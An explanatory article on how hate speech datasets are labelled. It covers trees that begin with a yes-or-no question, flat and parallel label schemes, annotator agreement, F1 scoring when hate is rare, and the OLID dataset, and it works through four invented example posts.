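# Hate speech labelling schemes that begin with a yes-or-no question, and what that question hides

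## What a labelling tree is and how its quality is measured

Hate speech detection means automatically deciding whether a text, usually a social media post, attacks people because of who they are. Platforms use detectors to pick out posts for removal or review, and social scientists use them to measure how much hate circulates online. Most detectors are classifiers, programs that assign each post one label from a fixed set. Many learn from thousands of posts, each labelled by a person called an annotator. Good labels are scarce, and *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) describes this as a central bottleneck.

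Large language models have reduced this need because they can classify a post from a written instruction alone, but somebody still has to check their answers. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested twelve systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and counted an answer as right when it matched the dataset's label. A detector's score therefore depends on which questions the dataset's builders asked their annotators, and in what order.

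### Hateful, offensive and toxic speech

Four invented posts serve as test cases throughout:

- (A) "This bloody train is late again."
- (B) "Mark, you are an idiot."
- (C) "Women should not be allowed to vote."
- (D) "He told my sister that women are too stupid to vote. Disgraceful."

Researchers usually distinguish hateful from offensive speech by the reason for the attack. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had annotators sort 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 into three classes. A tweet was hateful if it promoted violence or directly attacked, abused or threatened someone over a perceived characteristic such as gender or race. It was offensive if it contained insults, threats or swearing without being hateful, and neutral otherwise. On these definitions A and B are offensive. C is hateful if a call to strip women of the vote counts as an attack on them. D is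 neutral because its author repeats a sexist remark to condemn it. Researchers use the term counter-speech for posts like D, which challenge or condemn hateful speech, often while quoting it. B is not hateful, though it may look closer to hate than A does, because nothing in it ties Mark's supposed idiocy to a group he belongs to. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) points out that a personal attack need not have anything to do with the victim's identity.

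Toxicity is a wider idea. The term is familiar largely because of Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw is closing at the end of 2026. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it will probably make someone leave a discussion. This definition doesn't mention groups, and B fits it and A might. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found that some researchers had used toxicity scores to study hate speech without mentioning the mismatch. It also found that Jigsaw's instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, whatever its likely effect on the discussion.

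Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, analysed 20 definitions and found 14 recurring elements. In their scheme, offensive speech needs a form of communication, a target and malevolent content, so A, which has no human target, would not qualify. Hate speech needs all of these plus a motive, which is some inherent characteristic that the attacker attributes to the target's group. All hate speech is therefore offensive in this scheme, yet in *THOS* (2023), a labelled Twitter dataset, about 55% of the posts in the hate speech class contain no offensive language. The two probably just use "offensive" differently. Melis and colleagues mean a hostile message, whereas the THOS figure seems to concern wording. C, for example, is hostile but contains no swear words.

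There is no settled boundary for the hateful class. According to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, international human rights law contains no universal definition of hate speech. Barnes (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Hate Speech*, sets out the legal scholar Robert Post's four bases for a definition: the harm that speech causes, the ideas it conveys, the kinds of words it uses, and its connection to human dignity. A definition based on words would exclude a post like C, while one based on ideas would include it. Barnes raises the same difficulty by comparing "Arabs out of France" with a milder sentence reserving France for French nationals. Their content is roughly equivalent, but many readers would call only the first one hateful.

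A second dispute is over who can be a target. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) records tentative agreement that hate speech attacks people for their group membership or identity, but disagreement over whether only protected groups count. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, a set of test sentences for detectors, limit hate to protected groups and so label "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful. Tonneau and colleagues give "Greens are vermin" as an example of a hateful tweet, and political groups account for 66% of the hate they found in German. Under the HateCheck rule, most of those hateful German tweets would be labelled non-hateful. Other builders leave the matter open. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets and found that 23 report no definition.

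### A simple tree, and two alternatives

A labelling tree is a scheme in which the answer to one question about a post decides which question comes next. Its first question, which annotators answer for every post, is the root question. In most of the trees that Wang and colleagues surveyed, the root question is a yes-or-no one. A minimal tree of this kind could run as follows:

1. Is the post hateful? If not, stop.
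2. Whom does it target?
3. What type of hate is it: a threat, an insult, a call to exclude people?

For C, the annotator answers yes, then "women", then "a call to exclude people", so the final label records both the target and theKind of attack. For A, B and D, the annotator answers no and stops. All posts that get a "no" at the root question form the negative class, whatever the reason for the answer, so the dataset doesn't distinguish a complaint about a train from an insult to Mark or a protest against sexism.

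The annotator has made no mistake. Röttger and colleagues include posts similar to all of these in HateCheck (swearing aimed at no one, abuse of an individual, hate that the writer quotes to denounce it) and label them all non-hateful, which is correct under their definition. The information is missing because the annotator had no further question to answer.

One alternative is a flat list of classes, from which the annotator picks one in a single step. HateDay uses such a list (hateful, offensive and neutral), which puts A and B in the same class and D in a different one. Small changes in how the classes are defined can also move a post from one class to another. The prompts in *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets for African languages, describe neutral language as containing no bad language at all, so a literal reader could put D in the abusive class because it contains the word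 "stupid".

Builders can also use parallel labels, where annotators answer several questions about every post and no question depends on the answer to another. In *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis*, Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues (2019) collected labels for five aspects of each tweet: how direct it is, what kind of hostility it shows, which attribute it targets, which group it targets, and how the annotator feels on reading it. All 5,647 of their English tweets have a label for target attribute, including the 661 whose only hostility label is "normal". With a root question about hostility, annotators would have stopped before labelling the targets of those 661. The table applies the simple tree, HateDay's list and three invented parallel questions to the four posts.

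| Post | Simple tree | Flat list | Does it contain swearing? | Does it mention a social group? | Does the author demean someone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (train) | Not hateful | Offensive | Yes | No | No |
| B (Mark) | Not hateful | Offensive | No | No | Yes |
| C (vote) | Hateful, women, exclusion | Hateful | No | Yes | Yes |
| D (sister) | Not hateful | Neutral | No | Yes | No |

Only the parallel questions give each post its own pattern of answers, but they require three answers for every post, even the uninteresting ones. Anyone can also merge fine classes into coarse ones, but separating them again requires rereading the posts if only the coarse labels remain. For example, Paschalides and colleagues merged 548 offensive and 782 normal posts from the HateXplain dataset into 1,330 "non-hate" posts, a label that doesn't show which posts were offensive.

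### From several answers to one label

Several annotators usually judge each post, and they often disagree. Most dataset builders reduce the answers to one gold label, the label treated as correct in training and testing. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 48 datasets use a simple majority vote, 27 bring in additional annotators, and 9 discard the posts on which annotators disagreed, which tends to remove the difficult cases. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, had at least three people label each of about 25,000 tweets. A majority chose "hate speech" for 5% of the tweets, and all annotators chose it for only 1.3%, so at least one annotator disagreed with roughly three in four of the hate speech gold labels, which the labels do not show.

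A soft label keeps the distribution of annotators' answers instead of reducing them to a single gold label. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) gives the example of Perspective, where a comment that three of ten annotators find toxic gets a training label of 0.3. Suppose three of ten annotators call post D hateful because it repeats a sexist insult. The gold label is "not hateful" and the soft label is 0.3. In a tree, those three annotators would also go on to name women as the target, and a builder who keeps only the gold label at the root loses that answer too.

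Whether disagreement counts as a fault depends on the annotators' task. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one written rule, from descriptive annotation, in which each person gives their own judgement. A company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation suits a researcher who wants to know how opinions about hate differ, and taking a majority vote would discard those differences.

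Researchers compare annotators' consistency using an agreement coefficient, which measures how often annotators agree beyond chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The correction matters when one answer dominates. If two annotators each call a random 10% of posts hateful, they will agree on 82% of posts by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, the coefficient is only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing answers and ordered scales.

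Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by randomly splitting 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection as hateful or not. The first group answered the descriptive question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 0.78. The third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and reached 0.15. The short definition alone did not improve agreement. Annotators who had only a sentence or two of instruction seem to have relied on their own views, which is a problem for any root question that comes with one line of explanation.

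Agreement values vary widely in practice. Ousidhoum and colleagues report average Krippendorff scores between 0.153 and 0.244 for their five aspects. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), where annotators could answer yes, no or unsure, alpha was 0.54 for English, 0.65 for Greek and 0.74 for French. The hand-written sentences in HateCheck reached a kappa of 0.93, but Röttger and colleagues had written them to be clear-cut. A high value shows only that annotators answered the question consistently. If ten annotators all answer "no" for A, B and D, they agree perfectly, but the dataset doesn't record how the three posts differ.

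### Scoring a classifier when hate is rare

Accuracy, the share of posts a classifier labels correctly, is misleading here because hateful posts are rare. Tonneau and colleagues found that they made up 0.7% of tweets on average. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 posts are hateful. A classifier that never flags anything is useless, but it labels 990 posts correctly, an accuracy of 99%. A second classifier flags 20 posts, of which 6 are hateful. It misses 4 hateful posts and wrongly flags 14 harmless ones, so its accuracy is lower, at 98.2%.

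The F1 score brings out the difference. It combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second classifier has a precision of 6/20 = 0.30 and a recall of 6/10 = 0.60, which gives an F1 of 0.40 for the hateful class. The same calculation for the other class gives 0.99. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of all classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

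| Classifier | Accuracy | F1, hateful | F1, not hateful | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 99.0% | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Flags 20 posts, 6 of them hateful | 98.2% | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Davidson and colleagues' results show the same effect with real tweets. Their best model had an overall F1 of 0.90, but for the hate class its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51.

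Macro-F1 gives rare classes equal weight only if they are classes in the dataset. If the labels stop at "not hateful", the score for that class doesn't show errors on counter-speech separately. Röttger and colleagues could see such errors because they had recorded the kind of each test sentence. Perspective and two classifiers built on the language model BERT, all models from 2020, correctly classified 98% to 100% of the harmless swearing (like post A), 28% to 85% of the abuse of individuals (like B), and 16% to 33% of the quoted hate (like D). In Paschalides and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Sol reached a macro-F1 of 0.976 on HateCheck, so the best models can now handle sentences of this sort.

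The same model scored only 0.682 on a collection of real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, even though it was given that dataset's definition. Real comments are messier than test sentences, and the labels may also explain part of the gap, since a model can apply a definition correctly and still disagree with the annotators. Classifiers trained on one dataset lost up to 54 macro-F1 points on another.

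Some detectors, called cascades, copy the shape of the tree with a chain of classifiers, each of which receives only the posts that the one above passed on. The first classifies posts as hateful or not, the second identifies the target, and the third identifies the type. Errors accumulate from level to level. If each level is right about 90% of the hateful posts that reach it, only about 73% of hateful posts are labelled correctly at all three levels (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the root has a recall of 0.60, like the second classifier above, 40% of hateful posts never reach the classifiers for target and type, however accurate those are.

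## How common the yes-or-no first question is, and why dataset builders choose it

A label tree that starts with a yes-or-no question is the most common design among published hate speech datasets. The main evidence is the 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues, who sorted 135 datasets in 36 languages by the structure of their labels. They started from the Hate Speech Dataset Catalogue, a community website that lists 124 papers but few from after 2023. To find newer papers, they searched Google Scholar in January and February 2025 for "dataset" combined with words such as "hate", "offensive" and "aggressive", and considered the first three pages of results for each search. They left out narrower words like "racism" and "sexism" to avoid favouring particular kinds of hate.

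| Structure | What annotators choose | Datasets | Share of 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | An answer that leads to further labels | 54 | 40% |
| Binary | Yes or no | 34 | 25% |
| Multi-class | One of three or more classes | 24 | 18% |
| Parallel | Answers to several separate questions | 7 | 5% |
| Multi-label | Any number of labels from a flat list | 4 | 3% |
| Other, or not reported | | 10 | 7% |

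(The rows add up to 133, and the survey doesn't account for the other two.)

Of the 54 hierarchical datasets, 43 (80%) begin with a yes-or-no question, so Wang and colleagues' "almost all" is an overstatement. One exception is *ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset about abuse in conversations with AI systems, which begins with a five-point scale from +1 (not abusive) to −3 (strongly abusive). Post A, about the late train, would probably get −1, for impolite but still conversational language, and post B, the insult to Mark, would probably get −2. A yes-or-no question about hate would give both posts the same label.

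The 34 binary datasets also begin with a yes-or-no question, since that is their only question. Adding them to the 43 trees gives 77 datasets, or 57% of the total.

These counts are rough. They give a dataset that hundreds of researchers use the same weight as one that nobody has downloaded, and the survey mostly covers public datasets, so they may not reflect what companies do. They also depend on how the categories are defined. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* puts "multi-dimensional or multi-level" label sets in a single group, which would count a tree and a set of parallel labels as the same thing. Still, schemes that begin with a yes-or-no question have remained in use since the survey. *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian tweets, has a label for hate, then others for whether the hate is implicit, by what strategy, and whom it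 targets. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) includes among the common schemes those in which an annotator identifies hate and then specifies a subtype.

### The charge of oversimplification

Wang and colleagues object, in a single sentence, that a tree solves the problem of detail but "inherits the shortcomings of binary classification such as oversimplification". They don't explain how. They criticise plain binary datasets for missing distinctions and subcategories within hate, but the lower levels of a tree record those. Post C, a call to deny women the vote, gets a target and a type, for example. Wang and colleagues probably mean that the lower levels add no detail to posts labelled "no", and that annotators must still give a definite yes or no to a borderline post at the root.

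The sentence makes more sense alongside the survey's main idea, which comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber's "ideal type" is a simplified picture of something complicated, such as capitalism, that a researcher constructs to study it. It emphasizes the features the researcher thinks important instead of averaging real cases, so it depends on the researcher's point of view. Wang and colleagues treat each dataset's concept of hate speech as an ideal type, shaped by its builders' values, laws and cultural norms. As an example of what a dataset can miss, they give antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often make coded claims about global control without using a slur. If a team pictures hate as slurs and threats, its annotators will answer "no" to the first question for such a post, and the dataset won't record that the post was about Jews.

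They also borrow Weber's four ideal types of social action to describe why people post hate: to reach a goal, out of conviction, in anger, or from habit. A politician may use hate to win votes, while a Wikipedia editor may lose their temper. They suggest that moderators might struggle to tell such outbursts from more systematic hate. However, they don't propose the four types as labels and haven't assigned datasets to them.

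Wang and colleagues conclude that no breakdown of hate speech can be complete, and that builders should write down their assumptions instead of looking for a universal scheme. This advice is sensible, but it applies to flat lists and parallel labels as much as to trees, so it is not really an argument against the yes-or-no root. They also argue that yes-or-no roots oversimplify, and their counts show how common such roots are, but they state that they did not test annotation quality or how well classifiers perform with these datasets. We therefore cannot tell from their work whether the resulting labels or detectors are any worse.

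### A team that knew the limits and kept the question

Dataset builders had noticed the problem earlier. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) introduce their labels by saying that previous research shows the limits of using only "Hate" and "Not Hate". They then assign every entry to "Hate" or "Not Hate". They say they wanted to balance detail with categories that are conceptually distinct and simple for annotators to use.

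Their dataset has 41,255 entries, which trained annotators wrote over four rounds to fool a classifier. After each round, the team retrained the classifier on the new entries. From the second round on, each hateful entry also has a target and one of five types: derogation, animosity (subtle or implicit abuse), threatening language, dehumanisation, or support for hateful people, events and organisations. Post C would be "Hate", with women as the target and most likely derogation as the type, since there is no type for exclusion. Posts A, B and D would be "Not Hate".

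The types let the team see where the classifier was weak, since only 18.2% of the threatening entries fooled it, against 55.4% of those supporting hateful entities. For the 18,993 non-hateful entries there is only one such figure, 35.4%. Yet in the second round the annotators worked from a list of 12 kinds of non-hateful text that might trick the classifier. They also altered hateful entries just enough to reverse the label, for example by replacing a social group with "the local council", by negating the attack, or by quoting the hate and commenting on it, as post D does. The person writing such an entry knew why it wasn't hateful, but the label doesn't record the reason.

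### Fewer answers to collect

Cost is the most obvious argument for a root that lets annotators stop early. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, describe a dataset of 20,000 posts, each labelled by three annotators, of which 24% are sexist. Their tree has a yes-or-no root and two further levels. Suppose, for simplicity, that the three annotators always agree at the root and that each level is one question:

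- Root question: 20,000 posts × 3 annotators = 60,000 answers
- Two further questions about the sexist posts: 4,800 × 3 × 2 = 28,800 answers
- Total for the tree: 88,800 answers
- All three questions for every post: 20,000 × 3 × 3 = 180,000 answers

The tree saves 91,200 answers, or 51%. If a share *p* of the posts is positive and there are *k* further questions, a tree takes (1 + *kp*) / (1 + *k*) times as many answers as asking every question about every post. The saving grows as positives become rarer, but with two further questions it cannot exceed two thirds.

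| Share of positive posts | Answers with the tree | Answers with all three questions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61,200 | 180,000 | 66% |
| 15% | 78,000 | 180,000 | 57% |
| 24% | 88,800 | 180,000 | 51% |
| 54% | 124,800 | 180,000 | 31% |

The top row is close to what a random sample might contain, since Kirk and colleagues mention estimates of 0.1% or 1% for abuse online. Few builders would annotate such a sample, because even at 1%, 20,000 posts would yield only 200 positives. They usually select posts in ways that raise the hateful share, which gives up part of the saving. The bottom row matches *Learning from the Worst*, where 54% of the entries are hateful. The saving from a root question was fairly small there, which fits with the team giving simplicity, not cost, as its reason for using one.

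The tree saves a smaller share of working time than of answers, because annotators have to read every post under either design. If reading takes ten seconds and each answer five, the tree in the example takes 290 hours and the full set of questions 417, a saving of 30%. At the £16 an hour that Vidgen and colleagues paid, the difference is about £2,000. Builders can also choose a design between the two. One extra question about each of the 15,200 non-sexist posts would add 45,600 answers, for a total of 134,400, which is still a quarter below the 180,000 for the full set.

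Dataset builders consider how much work labelling takes. For *Abusive Language Detection in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021), annotators first labelled each comment as abusive or non-abusive, then marked which sentences were abusive. The team did not have them mark phrases because it wanted to limit the work in an "already difficult and time-consuming process".

Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, reduced the annotation work further. They collected replies to tweets by Argentine news outlets about articles related to COVID-19, and borrowed the structure of their scheme from OLID, the most copied tree of this kind. Annotators saw each reply with the news article and decided whether the reply was hateful. For hateful replies only, they also recorded whether the reply called for action and which of eight characteristics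 it attacked, including gender, social class and political views.

Two annotators read every reply, but a third read only those that at least one of the first two had marked as hateful. Skipping the third reading can't change a gold label, because two noes are already a majority of three, but it can change a soft label. If the first two annotators don't mark a post like D as hateful and a third would have, the post gets a score of 0 instead of 0.33.

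The finished dataset has 56,869 replies, of which 8,715 are hateful. The other 48,154, or 85%, have no label beyond "not hateful". Under the team's definition, an insult is hate speech only if it appeals, openly or implicitly, to a protected characteristic, so the negative class includes personal insults without such an appeal.

### A fallback when the finer labels fail

Another advantage is that the first question gives a classifier two large classes to learn from, even if some later categories are small. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) reviewed 63 datasets in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*. They write that social scientists generally favour detailed categories, but that these suit machine learning only if each one has enough examples and annotators can tell them apart consistently. In *Learning from the Worst*, the type for supporting hateful entities has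 207 entries, while "Hate" as a whole has 22,262. If a type is too small to use, its entries still count as examples of hate.

Results from the Argentine dataset support this. Pérez and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.70 for hateful replies when the classifier received each reply together with the news outlet's tweet. A second classifier, trained to identify the characteristic under attack, had F1 scores ranging from 0.77 for appearance to 0.42 for women. A moderator could use the first classifier's output, but a misogyny label that is so often wrong would be of little use.

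The coarse question isn't necessarily easier for people. In this dataset, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.579 for "hateful or not", but higher for calls to action (0.641) and for four of the eight characteristics, including racism (0.608) and appearance (0.735). The comparison is imperfect, since annotators reached the later questions only after a "yes". But deciding whether a reply is hateful requires judging everything about it at once, and people may find it easier to agree on whether a reply mocks someone's weight.

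Vidgen and Derczynski also warn that a broad binary label, such as abusive or not, can produce vague datasets and classifiers that are inappropriate for many uses. A narrower first question, such as one about Islamophobia, is less prone to this problem, but its negative class will include every other form of hate.

### Labels that cannot contradict each other

A tree also prevents annotators from giving answers that clash. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) point out that the hierarchy in *AHA-Memes*, a dataset of Arabic memes, keeps the fine labels consistent with the binary decision "by construction". If annotators instead answered two independent questions, whether a post is hateful and which of the five types from *Learning from the Worst* it shows, if any, they could give 2 × 6 = 12 pairs of answers. Six of these are contradictory or at least odd, because they combine "hateful"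 with no type or "not hateful" with one of the five types. The tree allows only the other six pairs.

This makes the data tidier, but contradictions can be informative. Suppose an annotator says that post C is not hateful but, in answer to a separate question, calls it a call to exclude women. Either the annotator made a mistake or the definition of hate is unclear about exclusion, and the builders would want to know which. In a tree, an annotator who answers "not hateful" never reaches the second question.

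Even if each annotator's answers are consistent, the combined labels may not be, because the three annotators can take different branches. Pérez and colleagues therefore needed extra rules for combining the answers. A reply counts as hateful if at least two annotators say so, and a hateful reply is labelled with any characteristic that at least one annotator selected. A reply that isn't hateful gets no other labels, even if one annotator named a characteristic, but the team planned to release the individual annotations as well.

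### Comparing and pooling datasets

Researchers often want to train or test a classifier on several datasets, and "hateful or not" may be the only question the datasets have in common. For their first classifier, Vidgen and colleagues pooled 11 English datasets into 468,928 entries, of which 22% were "hateful/toxic". Paschalides and colleagues used four datasets in their tests that define hate differently but all support a yes-or-no version of the task.

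There is less agreement on how to reduce a dataset's labels to yes or no. Paschalides and colleagues counted HateXplain's offensive posts as "non-hate", while *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) merges the offensive tweets in Davidson and colleagues' collection into "hate". If annotators had labelled an insult like post B offensive, it would be a negative example in the first experiment and a positive one in the second. Both sets of scores would still be presented as results for binary hate speech detection.

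Vidgen and Derczynski make a similar point about combining datasets. Two teams that set out to label the same thing may write different guidelines, or apply the same guidelines differently, and end up with data that can't be compared. In *Learning from the Worst*, the classifier trained on 11 pooled datasets did badly at first. In the first round, 54.7% of the annotators' entries fooled it, and it got only 60% of the HateCheck sentences right. These results don't isolate the effect of pooling, since the annotators were trying to fool the classifier and the older datasets had other weaknesses. But a shared yes-or-no label was not enough to turn the 11 datasets into a good combined dataset.

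### Decisions that are already yes or no

Finally, a platform either removes a post or leaves it up, so a yes-or-no label seems to match the decision it serves. This is a good reason to include such a label somewhere in the dataset, but a weaker reason to ask the question first. Detectors are used for research as well as moderation, and Vidgen and Derczynski add a third use, finding victims who need support. Even in moderation, someone reviewing a flagged post might well want to know what the classifier found. Kirk and colleagues add that an unexplained flag can confuse or anger the person who wrote the post, and is harder to challenge.

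Whether a post is hateful is also a different question from whether a platform should remove it. A platform that bans personal insults would want to remove post B and keep A and D, but it can't distinguish them using a label that puts all three in the negative class.

A dataset can supply a final yes or no without making it the first question. For three of their four datasets, Paschalides and colleagues reduced the definition of hate to two conditions: the post targets a protected group (or someone as a member of one), and it is abusive. A program can then compute the final label from the answers to both. Post A would fail both conditions and post B only the one about targeting, so both would be labelled "not hateful", but their answers would still differ.

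## OLID: offensive or not, then type, then target

The tree that the Argentine team borrowed comes from the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), a collection of 14,100 English tweets. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, who describe it in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019), built it because earlier datasets each dealt with one kind of bad behaviour, such as hate speech, cyberbullying or aggression, and they wanted a single scheme for all of them. They therefore put a broader question at the root, whether a tweet is offensive. Annotators are never asked whether it is hateful.

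### Three questions about each tweet

The questions, as Zampieri, Rosenthal and colleagues give them in *OffensEval 2023* (2023), are close to everyday language:

1. Is the text offensive? It is if it contains swearing or a targeted offence, whether direct or veiled. If not, stop.
2. Is the offensive text targeted? A targeted text insults or threatens somebody or something, while an untargeted one only contains swearing. If it is untargeted, stop.
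3. What is the target? The choices are an individual, a group, or "other", which covers organisations, situations, events and issues.

OLID defines a group as people who share an ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, political affiliation, religion or some other characteristic. It has no separate label for hate speech. Zampieri and colleagues write that many insults and threats against groups are what people commonly understand as hate speech, and that those against individuals often count as cyberbullying. Someone who wants hate speech from OLID therefore has to use the tweets labelled as offensive, targeted and aimed at a group as an approximation.

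Offensive tweets make up less than 3% of randomly selected tweets, according to *SOLID* (Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues, 2020). Aiming for about 30%, the OLID team searched Twitter for words and phrases that often occur in offensive messages. Of the tweets they found with "you are", 21% were offensive, compared with 38% for "liberals" and 59% for tweets that Twitter's own filter had marked as unsafe. Half of the dataset comes from political search terms, including "gun control", "MAGA" and "antifa". Because of this sampling, the class sizes below shouldn't be read as the make-up of offensive language on Twitter.

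### A quarter of the offensive tweets target a group

| Labels | Tweets | Share of all tweets | Share of offensive tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not offensive | 9,460 | 67.1% | |
| Offensive, untargeted | 551 | 3.9% | 11.9% |
| Offensive, targeted, individual | 2,507 | 17.8% | 54.0% |
| Offensive, targeted, group | 1,152 | 8.2% | 24.8% |
| Offensive, targeted, other | 430 | 3.0% | 9.3% |
| Total | 14,100 | 100% | 100% |

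Only 1,152 of the 4,640 offensive tweets target a group, while more than twice as many insult or threaten an individual. If someone used a perfect classifier for the root question to find attacks on groups, about three in four of the OLID tweets it flagged would be something else. This matters because the root labels are the easiest part of the dataset to use, and researchers looking for training data can easily confuse "offensive" with "hateful".

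The group class isn't quite hate speech either. It includes tweets such as "Poor sad liberals. No hope for them", which HateCheck's rule about protected groups would exclude. There may be many of these, because so many of the search terms were political. A hateful post can also target an individual. If someone told Mark's sister that she was too stupid to vote because she was a woman, an annotator could reasonably choose "individual", and the label would record nothing about gender. The true share of hate speech could therefore be higher or lower than 24.8%.

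Later descriptions of the scheme make this even less clear. Rosenthal and colleagues, who include several of OLID's creators, define the group label as "hate speech targeting a group" and leave political affiliation out of their list of characteristics, yet they give the tweet about liberals as an example of that label. The tweets hadn't changed, so a reader who knows only the later definition would expect the class to be narrower than it is.

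The smallest classes were also hard to learn. In the original experiments, the two neural classifiers scored an F1 of 0.00 for "other" targets. Zampieri and colleagues blame the small number of training examples (395) and the variety within the class, which groups a football league with a political issue.

### What the agreement figures cover

Two agreement figures accompany the dataset, but neither is strong evidence that its root labels are reliable. Before the main labelling, six experts tested the scheme on 300 tweets. For the root question, the team reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83, which is high but based on only five annotators and 21 tweets. If "offensive" and "not offensive" were equally common answers, a kappa of 0.83 would mean that the annotators split four to one on four or five of the 21 tweets, and one more such split would lower it by about 0.04. The kappa also seems to measure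 agreement among the experts, whereas crowdworkers on the platform Figure Eight labelled the full dataset.

Two crowdworkers labelled each tweet in the full dataset at all three levels. Their labels matched exactly for about 60% of tweets. For the other 40%, roughly 5,600 tweets, the team asked a third person and took a majority vote. Test questions had filtered out unreliable workers beforehand, but nobody corrected the crowd's labels afterwards, according to a note in *Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) v 1.0* (idontflow, 2018), a copy of the dataset's files.

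Much of the 60% agreement could be due to chance. Matching on one of five possible sets of labels is harder than matching on a single yes or no, but two thirds of the tweets are "not offensive", so chance matches are common. Two annotators who picked labels at random with the frequencies in the table above would match 49% of the time. The agreement coefficient would then be (0.60 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.2. This estimate is rough, since the final frequencies may differ from those of the first two annotators, but it is far below 0.83.

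The 60% agreement figure doesn't show at which level the annotators disagreed, but some of the disagreement must have been about whether a tweet was offensive. Two annotators could disagree about type or target only if both had called the tweet offensive, and a majority vote would then give it the gold label "offensive" too. Only 33% of tweets have that label, so disagreements about type or target can account for at most 33 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement. The true number is probably much lower, because reaching 33 would require such a disagreement on every offensive tweet.

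A year later, Rosenthal and four colleagues labelled 48 new tweets with the same tree. Their agreement was 0.988 on whether a tweet was offensive, 0.818 on type and 0.630 on target. Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020) call these values Fleiss' kappa in *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, but the formula in Rosenthal and colleagues' paper appears to measure plain agreement, without correcting for chance. The correction would matter here because the team had chosen tweets that classifiers had already labelled offensive, so "offensive" was nearly always the expected answer.

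The drop from level to level is still informative. Annotators had to name one target even if a tweet attacked, say, both a politician and her party. In the Argentine dataset, however, annotators agreed less about whether a reply was hateful than about several of the later questions. The two datasets' first questions differ in difficulty, and a single swear word can be enough to answer OLID's.

### The four posts in OLID's tree

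Post A ("This bloody train is late again") is offensive if the annotator counts "bloody" as swearing. It is most likely untargeted, since Rosenthal and colleagues give that label to a similar complaint that something is "a pain in the ass", though one could argue that the target is the train company, which would make it "other". Post B, which calls Mark an idiot, is easy to label as offensive, targeted and individual.

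Post C ("Women should not be allowed to vote") is hard to label. It contains no swearing, so it is offensive only if it is a "targeted offence", and the second question describes targeted posts as insults or threats. Denying women the vote isn't a threat, and it is an insult only in a broad sense. The guidelines allow offences to be "veiled", so many annotators would probably answer yes and then choose "group". Rosenthal and colleagues give the same labels to "We are a country of morons", which shows that a swear word isn't necessary, but that tweet contains an open insult. The guidelines don't mention calls to take away people's rights, so an annotator who reads them literally could put C in the negative class.

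Annotators could label Post D, which reports a sexist remark and calls it disgraceful, in at least three ways. The published guidelines have no rule for quoted or reported speech. An annotator who asks whether the text contains an insult would answer yes and choose "group", because the insult is about women. Another might decide that the author is attacking the man who made the remark, and choose "individual". A third would see a protest against sexism and answer "not offensive".

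The broad root question preserves the difference between A and B, which the simple tree in the first section lost. But it leaves it unclear how to label C, the only one of the four that is plausibly hateful.

Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) addressed some of these problems in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* by relabelling OLID's offensive tweets. They asked whether a tweet was abusive, meaning that its author used hurtful language to insult or offend another person or group. Swearing that isn't aimed at anyone doesn't count, and neither does quoted abuse, unless something shows that the tweet's author agrees with it. They also separated explicit abuse, which is visible in the wording, from implicit abuse, which a reader has to infer.

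| Post | OLID | Caselli and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A (train) | Offensive, untargeted | Not abusive |
| B (Mark) | Offensive, targeted, individual | Explicit abuse |
| C (vote) | Offensive, targeted, group; or not offensive | Probably implicit abuse |
| D (sister) | Not offensive; or offensive with a group or individual target | Not abusive |

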